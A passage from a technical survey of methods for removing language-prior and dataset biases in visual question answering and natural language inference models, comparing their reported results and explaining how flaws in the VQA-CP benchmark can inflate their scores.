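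where $H$ is entropy and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. A small $g$ flattens the bias-only probabilities, which raises their entropy. For the bananas, the entropy is 1 bit at $g = 0$, 0.47 bits at $g = 1$ and 0.10 bits at $g = 2$. On the reading-comprehension task, the penalty raised the average $g$ from 0.13 to 5.16. Because the entropy keeps falling beyond $g = 1$, the penalty can also push $g$ well past the value at which the main model is neutral, into the range where it learns the reverse of the prior.

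### Three synthetic tests

To compare the methods under known conditions, Clark and colleagues added artificial clues to MNLI, a language inference dataset with three labels. They added a token to the start of each hypothesis, either "0", "1" or "2", with each token standing for one label. The bias-only model took only this token as input. In the out-of-distribution test, the tokens were random.

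- **Indicator.** The token matches the right label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder.** The token matches the right label only 3% of the time, so it mostly rules one label out.
- **Dependent.** A second token at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the first is useful. In 80% of examples the second token is "0" and the first matches the label 90% of the time. In the rest the second token is "1" and the first is random.

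The table gives accuracy with random tokens. The last row comes from models that also trained on random tokens.

| Method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.36 | 68.06 | 63.23 |
| Reweighting | 75.44 | 70.36 | 69.81 |
| Bias product | 76.27 | 77.33 | 71.85 |
| Learned mixin | 76.29 | 77.80 | 75.75 |
| Learned mixin + penalty | 76.77 | 77.90 | 75.79 |
| Trained on random tokens | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.86 |

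Every method works on Indicator, but reweighting fails on Excluder. There the bias-only model gives the right label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights are almost equal. The label that the token rules out makes up 3% of the original data and only about 5.5% of the weighted data. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples where the bias doesn't hold. The product of experts doesn't have this problem because it lowers the ruled-out label's probability directly.

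The bias product fails on Dependent. The first token is right about 79% of the time across all examples, and the bias-only model predicts accordingly. But the main model also receives the second token, which shows when the first one is random. On those examples, it learns to cancel the frozen bias-only model's mistake by lowering its own score for the label the first token indicates. Clark and colleagues found that it gave that label an average probability of 22.5% on these examples, when an unbiased model would give it 33%. As with the overconfident banana model, the bias is reversed, here because the bias-only model is calibrated overall but badly overconfident on a group of examples that the main model can recognize.

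The learned mixin set $g$ to almost exactly 0 when the first token was random and to about 1.91 otherwise, and it gave the indicated label 34.5%. It relied much less on the token than the bias product did. When the test kept the token's original link to the label instead of using random tokens, the bias product's score rose 13 points to 84.98%, while the learned mixin's rose only 2 points to 77.70%. The penalty made little difference in any of the three tests because $g$ didn't collapse.

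### Results on VQA-CP and the cost of the penalty

On VQA-CP v2, only the learned weight made a large difference to UpDn.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.18 |
| Reweighting | 40.06 |
| Bias product | 39.93 |
| Learned mixin | 48.69 |
| Learned mixin + penalty | 52.05 |

The plain product gained less than a point. Cadene and colleagues had found something similar when they added their branch's output to the main model's logits, which amounts to a product of experts with both models trained together. The Dependent test suggests this may happen because a bias-only model that receives only the question's opening words makes errors that the main model can predict from the rest of the question and the image.

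The learned weights fit this explanation. Across the test questions, $g$ had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the bias-only model's expected accuracy. $g$ was 4.65 for the training question "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer, "no", was right. It was 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?" and 0.17 for a "How many birds?" question with the answer 17.

However, a weight of 4.65 is far above 1, so the main model may be learning to favor rare training answers, which improves scores on VQA-CP. The penalty moves $g$ further in this direction, raising these three weights to 5.96, 0.48 and 1.95. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, 0.36, on the test set, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

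Both *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* and Niu and colleagues list scores by answer type and for copies trained on VQA v2. Their overall VQA-CP figures differ slightly from those in the original paper.

| Model | Dataset | Overall | Yes/No | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | VQA-CP v2 | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
| + learned mixin | VQA-CP v2 | 48.78 | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 |
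| + learned mixin and penalty | VQA-CP v2 | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |
| UpDn | VQA v2 | 63.48 | 81.18 | 42.14 | 55.66 |
| + learned mixin | VQA v2 | 63.26 | 81.16 | 42.22 | 55.22 |
| + learned mixin and penalty | VQA v2 | 56.35 | 65.06 | 37.63 | 54.69 |

Without the penalty, almost all of the gain on VQA-CP comes from Yes/No questions, and the copy trained on VQA v2 loses only 0.22 points. Either the method is harmless on VQA v2, or $g$ has collapsed and the method has very little effect. Accuracy on Other questions barely changes, so these scores show no sign of the problem the "tennis" example would predict, in which the model gives the wrong kind of answer.

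The penalty raises accuracy on VQA-CP by about 3 points, mostly through Number questions, and lowers it on VQA v2 by 6.91 points, mostly through Yes/No questions. Yes/No accuracy on VQA v2 falls below that of the 2017 question-only model, as it did for RUBi in Han and colleagues' replication. Niu and colleagues conclude that the penalty overcorrects the language bias.

The formula for $p$ shows how this could happen. Suppose the answers to a question type are 60% "no" and 40% "yes", a mild skew of the kind that remains in VQA v2. With $g = 5$, the bias-only model contributes to $p$ as if the split were 88% to 12%. A main model that can't tell the answer from the image then learns to give "no" a probability of about 16%, so it answers "yes" and gets most of these questions wrong.

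A later experiment avoids some of the problems with these comparisons. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) applied the learned mixin with the penalty to LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images and captions. They set aside 40,000 test questions for choosing the penalty's strength and 40,000 training questions for measuring in-domain accuracy, so one trained model produced both scores. Accuracy on the remaining test questions rose from 57.65% to 70.32%, while in-domain accuracy fell from 76.95% to 70.78%. The gain is nearly as large as UpDn's, so the method still helped a pretrained model. However, the tuning questions came from the test distribution, and the penalty's strength may have been fitted to it.

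### Guessable examples stop teaching the main model

Clark and colleagues object in their 2019 paper that their own approach effectively shrinks the training set. When the bias-only model already predicts the right answer, the combined loss is low and the main model learns little from the example. In the banana example, the 100 photographs initially push the logits of the right answers up by a total of 50 in ordinary training, but by only 18 in product-of-experts training. If 99 of the 100 bananas were yellow and the bias-only model gave yellow a probability of 99%, the product-of-experts total would be about 2.

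He et al. derive the gradient at two extremes. If the bias-only model is certain and right, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the bias-only model spreads its probability evenly, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training. They cite the loss of effective training data as one reason their models were less accurate in-domain. The models also converged slowly, and they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, for eight epochs instead of four and their smaller networks for 80 instead of 30. As a baseline, they tried deleting every example that the bias-only model gets right, which lowered in-domain accuracy much more.

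The loss would matter less if the main model could learn only the shortcut from these examples. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested that assumption on MNLI and FEVER. They took examples that both an ordinary main model and a bias-only model got right, deleted one word at a time, and recorded how much each deletion changed the score of the right label. The two models relied on clearly different words in about a third of these examples, and in close to half for one of the four combinations of dataset and bias-only model. In one MNLI example, the bias-only model predicted a contradiction mainly from the word "never", while the main model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis.

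Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting such examples wastes training data, although they note that the main model might be using a different shortcut. A banana photograph could be useful in the same way, because it still shows what a yellow banana looks like even though "yellow" is easy to guess from the question.

Clark and colleagues say that an ideal method would keep these examples and make the main model solve them in other ways. They suspect this would require control over how the model processes each example. The loss grows with the strength of the bias-only model. In their 2020 experiments, they replaced the bias-only model with smaller, frozen models that received the full input. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance, probably because the frozen models had learned valid ways of solving the task, so training no longer pushed the main model to learn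 them.

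## Other choices of bias model and of when to remove the bias

RUBi and the learned mixin both use a question-only model to change the training loss, then discard it after training. Later methods each change one part of this procedure. Counterfactual VQA keeps the question-only model and subtracts its influence at test time. Greedy ensembles fit the bias models first and train the main model on what those models fail to predict. Two other methods replace the question-only model, one with a small general-purpose model and the other with a network that imitates the main model's answers.

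### Subtracting the question's effect at test time

Niu and colleagues keep the question-only model because its predictions indicate what kind of answer a question calls for. They use a causal graph, a diagram of which things directly affect which others, to decide what to subtract. In their graph, the question and the image each affect the answer both directly and through a combined representation of the two. Niu and colleagues define language bias as the question's direct effect on the answer.

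Their network has a question-only branch, an image-only branch and the usual branch that combines the two. These give each answer the scores $z_q$, $z_v$ and $z_k$. In the version that does best on VQA-CP, the full score is $\log\sigma(z_q+z_v+z_k)$. To estimate what the question contributes by itself, Niu and colleagues replace $z_v$ and $z_k$ with a learned constant $c$, the same for every answer, as if the model had never received the image. They then subtract one score from the other:

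$$\text{TIE} = \log\sigma(z_q+z_v+z_k) - \log\sigma(z_q+2c).$$

TIE stands for total indirect effect, and the model picks the answer with the highest TIE. Suppose the photograph shows a green banana, the question asks for its color, and $c$ is 0.

| Answer | $z_q$ | $z_v+z_k$ | Full score | Question's share | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| green | 0 | 2 | −0.13 | −0.69 | 0.57 |
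| tennis | −5 | −2 | −7.00 | −5.01 | −1.99 |

"Yellow" has the highest full score, but "green" has the highest score after the subtraction. If the scores were added without the logarithm and the sigmoid, $z_q$ would cancel out. The nonlinear formula keeps some of the question's influence, but not always in a useful direction. If the photograph also showed a tennis court and the other two branches gave "tennis" a score of 2, "tennis" would have a TIE of 1.96 and beat "green". Whenever $z_v+z_k$ exceeds $2c$, the formula favors answers that the question makes less likely. It therefore selects the right kind of answer only if the other branches have learned to rule out the wrong kinds.

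The table gives results for UpDn and for Cadene and colleagues' baseline network. The VQA v2 scores come from separately trained copies.

| Model | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/No | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| + Counterfactual VQA | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 | 63.54 |
| Baseline network | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 | 63.10 |
| + Counterfactual VQA | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 | 60.94 |

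On UpDn, the whole gain comes from Yes/No questions. Part of it comes from training with the extra branches. When Niu and colleagues tested UpDn's combined branch alone, as RUBi does, it scored 47.29%. The subtraction added the other 6 points, mostly by raising Yes/No accuracy from 72.26% to 91.15%. The method depends on sharing one constant across all answers. When they let the baseline network learn a separate constant for each answer, the score fell to 27.52%.

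Niu and colleagues conclude from the VQA v2 results that their method doesn't over-correct, but their supplementary results give some reason to doubt this. On held-out questions that follow VQA-CP's training frequencies, the baseline network with Counterfactual VQA scored 57.86% overall. It scored 66.24% on the Yes/No questions, far below its 90.61% on those in the test set. Grand and Belinkov's adversary left a smaller gap of the same kind on VQA-CP v1, and their plain Pythia scored 67.76% overall on similar held-out questions from VQA-CP v2. Debiasing seems to reduce in-domain accuracy slightly when the training answers are mildly skewed, as in VQA v2, and by much more when they are as skewed as in VQA-CP.

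The same framework also covers RUBi and the learned mixin, which Niu and colleagues describe as using a simpler graph with no direct arrow from image to answer. Discarding the question-only branch at test time amounts to blocking the question's direct arrow, which leaves the answers in the order of the main model's own logits. Subtracting the question's effect gives a different ranking. For RUBi, the score becomes

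$$(z_k - c)\,\sigma(z_q),$$

so the mask stays in use after training. This change raised RUBi's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 47.11% to 54.69% and lowered it on VQA v2 from 61.16% to 60.53%. Yes/No accuracy on VQA-CP rose by 21 points, while accuracy on Other questions fell by one. The mask's problem with signs returns here, because a smaller mask value raises the score of any answer whose logit is below $c$.

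For the learned mixin, the subtraction requires another constant to offset the learned weight. The best value of this constant would have added more than 8 points on the VQA-CP v2 test set, but the training procedure did not find it.

### Fitting the bias models first

Han and colleagues argue that a single question-only model captures only part of the language bias. They distinguish distribution bias (how often each answer follows a question's opening words) from shortcut bias (the link between a particular question and its answer). They count training answers to measure the distribution bias and train a question-only branch to capture the shortcut bias. Their method, greedy gradient ensemble, fits the two biases in that order, then trains the main model on what remains.

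The idea resembles gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from a series of models, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. The negative gradient of the loss shows how much further a prediction should move, and Han and colleagues use it as the next model's target. If $H$ is the sum of the bias models' outputs for the right answer, the target for that answer is

$$\tilde y = 2\,\sigma(-2H),$$

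and the target for every wrong answer stays at 0. Boosting keeps all the models, whereas Han and colleagues keep only the last.

Suppose "yellow" and "green" are each right for 10% of the questions that begin "What color is the", but "yellow" is right for 90% of those about bananas and "green" for the other 10%. $H$ starts at 0.1 for both answers, so the question-only branch trains toward 0.90 instead of 1 for the correct answer. If it fits these targets well, it outputs 0.81 for "yellow" and 0.09 for "green" on banana questions. Adding $H$ gives 0.91 and 0.19. The main model's target is then 0.28 for "yellow" when the banana is yellow, and 0.81 for "green" when it is green.

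Han and colleagues trained UpDn with each kind of bias separately and with both.

| Training | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/No | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.89 | 43.01 | 12.07 | 45.82 | 63.79 |
| Distribution bias only | 48.27 | 70.75 | 13.42 | 47.53 | 62.79 |
| Shortcut bias only | 44.62 | 47.64 | 14.34 | 48.89 | 62.14 |
| Both, fitted in order | 57.32 | 87.04 | 27.75 | 49.59 | 59.11 |
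| Both, outputs added | 35.46 | 42.66 | 12.38 | 38.01 | 56.85 |

Training all three models together on the sum of their outputs (last row) does worse than plain UpDn, so fitting the bias models first evidently matters. Unlike the adversary and RUBi, the full method raised UpDn's accuracy on Other questions, by almost 4 points. It lowered accuracy on VQA v2 by 4.7 points, with Yes/No accuracy falling from 80.94% to 73.27%.

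The method also widened the gap in grounding between right and wrong answers from about 4 points to 15. The gap grew because the share of answers with attention on the relevant region fell by 13 points for wrong answers but only 1.5 for right ones.

### Over-correction and a gradual start

A follow-up by the same team, *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021), attributes the in-domain losses to "bias over-estimation". When the bias models are confident and right, the main model's target approaches zero, so the main model gets too little training on those examples to learn what they look like. On skewed data, the new targets can also reverse the skew, as happened for questions beginning "Is this". The problem was worst in an earlier version that used a softmax and scored 52.17% on VQA v2, 11 points below UpDn trained the same way.

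Their remedy becomes clear when the loss is written for an example with one right answer $a$. Let $b_a$ be the bias models' probability for that answer and $p_a$ the main model's. With cross-entropy, the greedy loss is

$$L = -(1-\lambda_t\, b_a)\log p_a,$$

with $\lambda_t$ fixed at 1. This is the same weighting that Clark and colleagues tested as a simple baseline, though here the bias models learn in sequence and alongside the main model. General Greedy De-bias instead raises the weight gradually, with $\lambda_t = \sin(\pi t/2T)$ at epoch $t$ of $T$. Such a schedule is a form of curriculum learning, in which the mix of easy and hard examples changes over the course of training.

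If $b_a$ is 0.9 for a yellow banana, the example's weight is 1 at the start, 0.36 halfway through and 0.10 at the end. For a green banana with $b_a = 0.1$, the weight falls only from 1 to 0.93 and then to 0.90. The main model can therefore learn from the common examples before they lose most of their weight. Grand and Belinkov delayed their adversary for a similar reason, but the greedy method doesn't reverse gradients.

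Han and colleagues ran the new version four times and re-ran several earlier methods on UpDn, so their comparison is more even than most.

| Training | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.81 | 63.57 |
| RUBi | 46.68 | 58.74 |
| Learned mixin | 49.13 | 63.46 |
| Learned mixin + penalty | 53.30 | 58.06 |
| Greedy, no curriculum | 56.95 | 59.51 |
| Greedy, with curriculum | 59.37 | 62.15 |

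The curriculum improved both scores and reduced the accuracy loss on VQA v2 to 1.4 points. On VQA-CP, most of the improvement came from Number questions, where accuracy rose from 25.97% to 38.11%.

A test on handwritten digits shows how sensitive the result is to $\lambda_t$. In the training images, 99.9% of the digits had a background color that matched their label. With $\lambda_t$ fixed at 1, the model scored 68.31% when the colors never matched and 91.42% when they matched as in training. Lowering $\lambda_t$ to 0.95 cut the first score to 58.79% but raised the second to 99.96%. The curriculum scored 67.01% and 99.58%, close to the higher score in each case.

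The method still needs some examples that break the pattern. If every banana in the training set were yellow, the bias models would eventually predict all of them correctly, and the weights would shrink toward zero without giving the main model anything else to learn.

### A weak model that finds the shortcuts

The main versions of these methods require someone to identify the shortcut first. In their first paper, Han and colleagues also tried a greedy version without this requirement, in which the bias model receives the main model's combined representation of image and question. It raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.89% to 44.53%. *Learning from others' mistakes* instead uses a bias model that receives the whole input but has little capacity. The bias model is TinyBERT, a language model with 4 million parameters, and the main model is BERT, with 110 million. TinyBERT trains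 first, and BERT then trains with it in a product of experts. This assumes that a small model will mostly learn easy patterns, many of them shortcuts.

To check this, the team examined 1,000 MNLI training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted that the hypothesis followed from the premise, and the two sentences shared at least five words. Researchers had already identified both shortcuts by hand, but the team had not built either into TinyBERT.

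In the next table, the HANS columns separate examples where word overlap suggests the right label from those where it suggests the wrong one. The last row shows results when ordinary cross-entropy is added to the loss with a weight of 0.3.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, overlap helps | HANS, overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.52 | 98.12 | 26.74 |
| Product with TinyBERT | 81.35 | 81.13 | 56.41 |
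| + ordinary loss | 83.32 | 94.51 | 41.35 |

The product doubled accuracy on the misleading examples but lowered accuracy on MNLI by 3 points. Adding the ordinary loss recovered about two thirds of the drop on MNLI but halved the gain on the misleading examples.

The method depends on how weak the bias model is. With a bias model of 41.4 million parameters, BERT scored 97% on the misleading HANS examples but 3% on the others, and only 28% on MNLI, which has three labels. HANS is split evenly between the two kinds of example, so BERT's overall score there was 50%, no better than giving the same answer every time. The larger bias model had probably learned much of the task itself, like the frozen models that Clark and colleagues tried in 2020. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut will also find it hard to tell when the bias model is too strong. These experiments cover only text.

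### A bias model that imitates the main model

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering*, start from a different objection. A question-only model learns which answers are common in the data, but the main model may have other biases. Their bias model, GenB, therefore learns from the main model's own answers. It has the same design as UpDn and receives the real question, but a generator network replaces the image features with features made from random noise. It trains on three losses:

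- **Ground truth.** The usual loss for predicting the right answer.
- **Adversarial.** A third network learns to distinguish the main model's answer scores from GenB's, and GenB learns to make them indistinguishable.
- **Distillation.** GenB's answer probabilities should match the main model's on each example.

The main model trains at the same time, toward a modified version of Han and colleagues' target:

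$$\tilde y = \min\big(1,\; 2\,\sigma(-2y_b)\big),$$

where $y_b$ is GenB's raw logit for the right answer. With one question-only branch, Han and colleagues first pass the logit through a sigmoid, so their target can't fall below 0.24. The modified target has no such floor. A logit of 2 gives a target of 0.29 in the original version and 0.04 in the new one, which almost tells the main model that the right answer is wrong.

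Cho and colleagues also found that GenB worked better if it received the real image when setting these targets, although it had been trained only on noise. They don't clearly explain why, noting only that its output then varies more.

The table compares several bias models, all used with the new target on VQA-CP v2.

| Bias model | Overall | Yes/No | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.94 | 42.46 | 11.93 | 45.09 |
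| Ordinary UpDn | 52.47 | 88.20 | 30.09 | 40.38 |
| Question-only | 56.68 | 89.30 | 20.78 | 49.43 |
| GenB, ground truth only | 56.98 | 88.82 | 19.39 | 49.86 |
| GenB, + adversarial | 56.54 | 89.06 | 21.29 | 49.79 |
| GenB, + distillation | 57.06 | 88.91 | 23.24 | 49.65 |
| GenB, all three losses | 59.15 | 88.03 | 40.05 | 49.25 |

A plain question-only model provides most of the gain. Training it to imitate the main model adds about 2.5 points, all from Number questions, and it does so only when GenB uses both imitation losses. The choice of target affects the score more than imitation does. With Han and colleagues' original target, the full GenB model raised UpDn to only 49.51%, and with RUBi's loss the score fell to 30.77%, well below plain UpDn.

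GenB's in-domain cost is among the largest of these methods. On VQA v2, UpDn fell from 63.52% to 57.87%.

### Comparisons from 2025

The side-by-side lists of these methods in recent papers are less informative than they look. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (Peng and Wei, 2025) gives VQA-CP v2 scores of 55.05% for Counterfactual VQA, 57.32% for greedy gradient ensemble, 59.37% for General Greedy De-bias and 59.15% for GenB. All four match the original papers exactly, so they were almost certainly copied rather than rerun. The Counterfactual VQA score also comes from Cadene and colleagues' network, while the other three come from UpDn, on which Counterfactual VQA scored 53.55%.

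Peng and Wei's own method trains UpDn to match the answer probabilities of D-VQA, an already debiased model, and lowers an example's weight when UpDn starts to fit it better than D-VQA does. It scores 62.86%, about one point higher than D-VQA's 61.91%. Peng and Wei list D-VQA among the methods that augment the training data but place their own among those that don't, although it depends on D-VQA's predictions.

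Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, combine a generative bias model like GenB with a new way of relating the objects in an image. Changing both at once makes it harder to attribute a higher score to the debiasing.

Ranking methods by VQA-CP alone also hides how much accuracy they lose on VQA v2. GenB and General Greedy De-bias are only 0.2 points apart on VQA-CP v2, but GenB scores more than 4 points lower on VQA v2.

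## Why gains on VQA-CP can come from inverting the answer distribution

The VQA v2 scores in these comparisons can hide much of the in-domain accuracy a method loses, because each comes from a second copy of the model trained on different data. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues describe this as one of three flaws in how researchers use VQA-CP. The other two are that the distribution of test answers is roughly the inverse of the training distribution, and that researchers choose their settings on the test set. As a result, a method can gain many points by training a model to avoid the common training answers, even if the model uses the image no better than before.

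### How the flaws favor question-only methods

In VQA-CP, the answers that are common in training for a given question opening tend to be rare in the test set. Suppose that for one opening, the answer is "no" for 90% of the training questions and "yes" for 90% of the test questions. If each question has one right answer, models that can't use the image would score as follows.

| What the model answers | In-domain accuracy | Test accuracy |
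|---|---|---|
| "No", following the prior | 90% | 10% |
| "Yes" or "no" at random | 50% | 50% |
| "Yes", reversing the prior | 10% | 90% |

Debiasing should remove the model's preference for "no" so that its answer depends on the image. But the test score is highest if the method overcorrects and teaches the model to prefer "yes", as a product of experts can when its bias-only model is overconfident. A question-only model makes overcorrection easy because it identifies the answer to avoid.

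Teney and colleagues also make this point with probabilities. An ordinary model estimates $P(A \mid Q, V)$, the probability of an answer given the question and the image. Many methods for VQA-CP in effect estimate $P(A \mid Q, V, T, S)$, where $T$ is the question type and $S$ is whether the example is in the training or test set. Knowing $S$ helps only because of how VQA-CP was built.

Tuning on the test set can cause unintended over-correction. Most of these methods have a coefficient that sets the strength of the debiasing, and the value that scores best on the test set may reverse the prior. Tuning this way is bad practice with any dataset, but it is riskier here because the best settings for the test set can be far from the best ones for data like the training set.

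Retraining on VQA v2 makes the damage hard to detect because "yes" and "no" are about equally common there, so a method that reverses the prior has little to reverse. The model trained on VQA v2 may do well in-domain even though the one trained on VQA-CP would do badly on new questions from its own training distribution.

### Baselines that exploit the flaws

To show how much these flaws can raise a score, Teney and colleagues built several baselines that they describe as having no practical use. They held out 8,000 VQA-CP v2 training questions to measure the same model's accuracy both in-domain and on the test set.

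The simplest baseline matches a question's opening words to one of the 65 question types and draws a random answer according to the training frequencies for that type. The inverted version draws answers in inverse proportion to their training frequency. If an opening has 95 "no" answers and 5 "yes" answers in training, the ordinary version draws "yes" 5% of the time and the inverted version 95% of the time. Answers that never occur with an opening keep a probability of zero. The team also dropped rare answers, which would otherwise get very large weights, leaving only "yes", "no", "1", "2", "3" and 1,100 answers of the Other type.

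Another baseline, top-answer masking, trains UpDn normally. At test time, it discards the highest-scoring answer and returns the second-highest-scoring one. The table lists a third baseline, the random-image regularizer, with two different values of its weight $\lambda$.

| Model | Test overall | Yes/No | Number | Other | In-domain | VQA v2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
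| Random answers | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 37.62 | 31.98 |
| Random answers, inverted | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 | 27.52 |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 | 31.84 |
| UpDn + random images, λ = 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| UpDn + random images, λ = 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

The inverted guesser beat every published method in the team's comparison on both Yes/No and Number questions. It used only the opening words of each question and no image, and it could answer Number questions only with 1, 2 or 3. It scored almost nothing on Other questions because it had hundreds of possible answers and tended to pick the rarest.

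Top-answer masking, which discards the model's highest-scoring answer, nearly doubled UpDn's Yes/No accuracy on the test set. However, in-domain accuracy fell from 64.73% to 30.90%. Test-set accuracy on Other questions fell by half, because when the model recognizes an object correctly, its second choice is usually wrong.

Guessing also scores well above 50% on Yes/No questions, because both "yes" and "no" can receive credit when annotators disagree. On VQA v2, where the two answers are nearly balanced, the guessers score 65.55% and 64.11%. UpDn's Yes/No scores on VQA-CP v2 with the full adversarial method (65.49%) and with RUBi (67.05%) are therefore close to what guessing would achieve.

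Inverted guessing can even compete on overall accuracy if another model handles the Other questions. Teney and colleagues note that a simple classifier can identify the answer type of more than 99% of questions. Such a classifier could send Yes/No and Number questions to the inverted guesser, and Other questions to a plain UpDn trained only on that type, which scores 45.96% on them. Weighted by each type's share of the test set, the combination would score about 57% overall, roughly the same as greedy gradient ensemble. It would ignore the image for 44% of the questions and use no debiasing for the rest. Its in-domain accuracy would be about 51%, some 13 points below UpDn's.

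### The random-image regularizer

The random-image regularizer resembles the published question-only methods more closely. For each training example, the team made a copy with the same question but the image features of another example in the same batch. The network trains normally on the real pairs. On the mismatched pairs, it trains to lower the probability of the original right answer:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{VQA}\big(f(q_i, v_i), a_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(q_i, \tilde v_i)\big)[a_i],$$

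where $\tilde v_i$ is the random image. If the network still gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 when the question about a banana comes with a photograph of a tennis match, the second term adds $0.9\lambda$ to the loss. The random image usually provides no evidence for the answer, so a high probability must come mostly from the question.

Given a random image, the main model is effectively a question-only model, and the loss penalizes it for guessing correctly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' adversary served the same purpose, but it was a separate network and needed reversed gradients. Here one network serves as both the main model and the question-only model, and all of it trains on the combined loss. The idea resembles the random-premise method that Belinkov and colleagues used for natural language inference.

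The two methods have different ideal outcomes, however. Hiding the question from a well-trained adversary leaves it guessing from the overall answer frequencies. The random-image term rewards a network for going further. Take an opening with 90% "no" answers, and let $p$ be the network's probability of "no" when the image is random and "yes" is the only alternative. The average penalty is

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p,$$

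which is lowest at $p = 0$, when the network always says "yes". The term therefore rewards reversing the prior. With thousands of candidates, an answer that is never right for the opening, such as "tennis", would lower the penalty even more. The loss on real pairs works against both outcomes, and the network can also learn to respond differently when the image doesn't fit the question.

A random image can also leave the original answer correct. If a photograph has no clock tower, a replacement probably has none either, but the loss still penalizes "no". Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *QIRL*, give the example of a question about a cat paired with a random image that also shows a cat. Their method avoids this by captioning the original image, rewriting the caption to change its meaning, and generating a new image from the rewritten caption.

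With $\lambda = 12$, the value with the best overall test score, the regularizer raised UpDn from 38.82% to 55.37%, higher than any of the published methods in the 2020 comparison. But in-domain accuracy fell by 10.5 points, and the model did much better on Yes/No questions in the test set (83.89%) than in-domain (64.22%), the same warning sign as with Grand and Belinkov's adversary. When the model was retrained on VQA v2 with the same $\lambda$, the regularizer lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points, so a paper that followed the usual practice would have reported a large gain with a modest loss in accuracy.

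Some of the improvement may nevertheless be real. With $\lambda = 5$, accuracy on Other questions rose from 43.95% to 45.99% on the test and fell from 55.66% to 53.40% in-domain. Inverted guessing can't explain the rise, as it scores nearly zero on these questions. When the team trained and tested only on Other questions, the trade-off was slightly better:

| λ, Other questions only | In-domain | Test |
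|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain UpDn) | 59.14 | 45.96 |
| 2 | 57.52 | 47.85 |
| 4 | 56.89 | 47.95 |
| 12 | 53.27 | 46.20 |

The model achieves nearly all of the gain at $\lambda = 2$, where it loses 1.6 points in-domain. Above $\lambda = 4$, both scores decline. Teney and colleagues take the small in-domain loss at moderate weights as a sign of better generalization. This seems plausible, though a milder version of the inversion could still contribute to the gain, for instance if the model chooses the less common of two colors when it is unsure. The gain is only two points, and the paper gives single figures for these runs.

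Two other methods in the same comparison improved accuracy on Other questions with a smaller in-domain loss or none. Gradient supervision, which trains on pairs of similar examples with different answers, raised accuracy by about 1.4 points both in-domain and on the test set. Unshuffling gained 4.73 points on the test set and lost 0.76 in-domain. A reversed prior does not easily explain an improvement on both sets, because it should raise test accuracy and lower in-domain accuracy.

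### Does it matter where the model looks?

Methods that try to improve visual grounding directly can also gain on VQA-CP for the wrong reason. HINT and SCR, both from 2019, train a model so that its answers depend more on the image regions people consider relevant, and each raises UpDn's test accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the human importance scores reversed, so that the least relevant regions counted as most important. They also tried random scores, either fixed or redrawn every epoch. The table gives averages over five runs.

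| Regions marked as important | HINT, VQA-CP v2 | SCR, VQA-CP v2 | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn each epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Irrelevant regions helped as much as relevant ones, and the small differences on VQA-CP were not statistically significant. The versions were also right or wrong on the same questions for about 90% or more of the test. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training made the models forget the language prior, which would raise the test score regardless of which regions they used.

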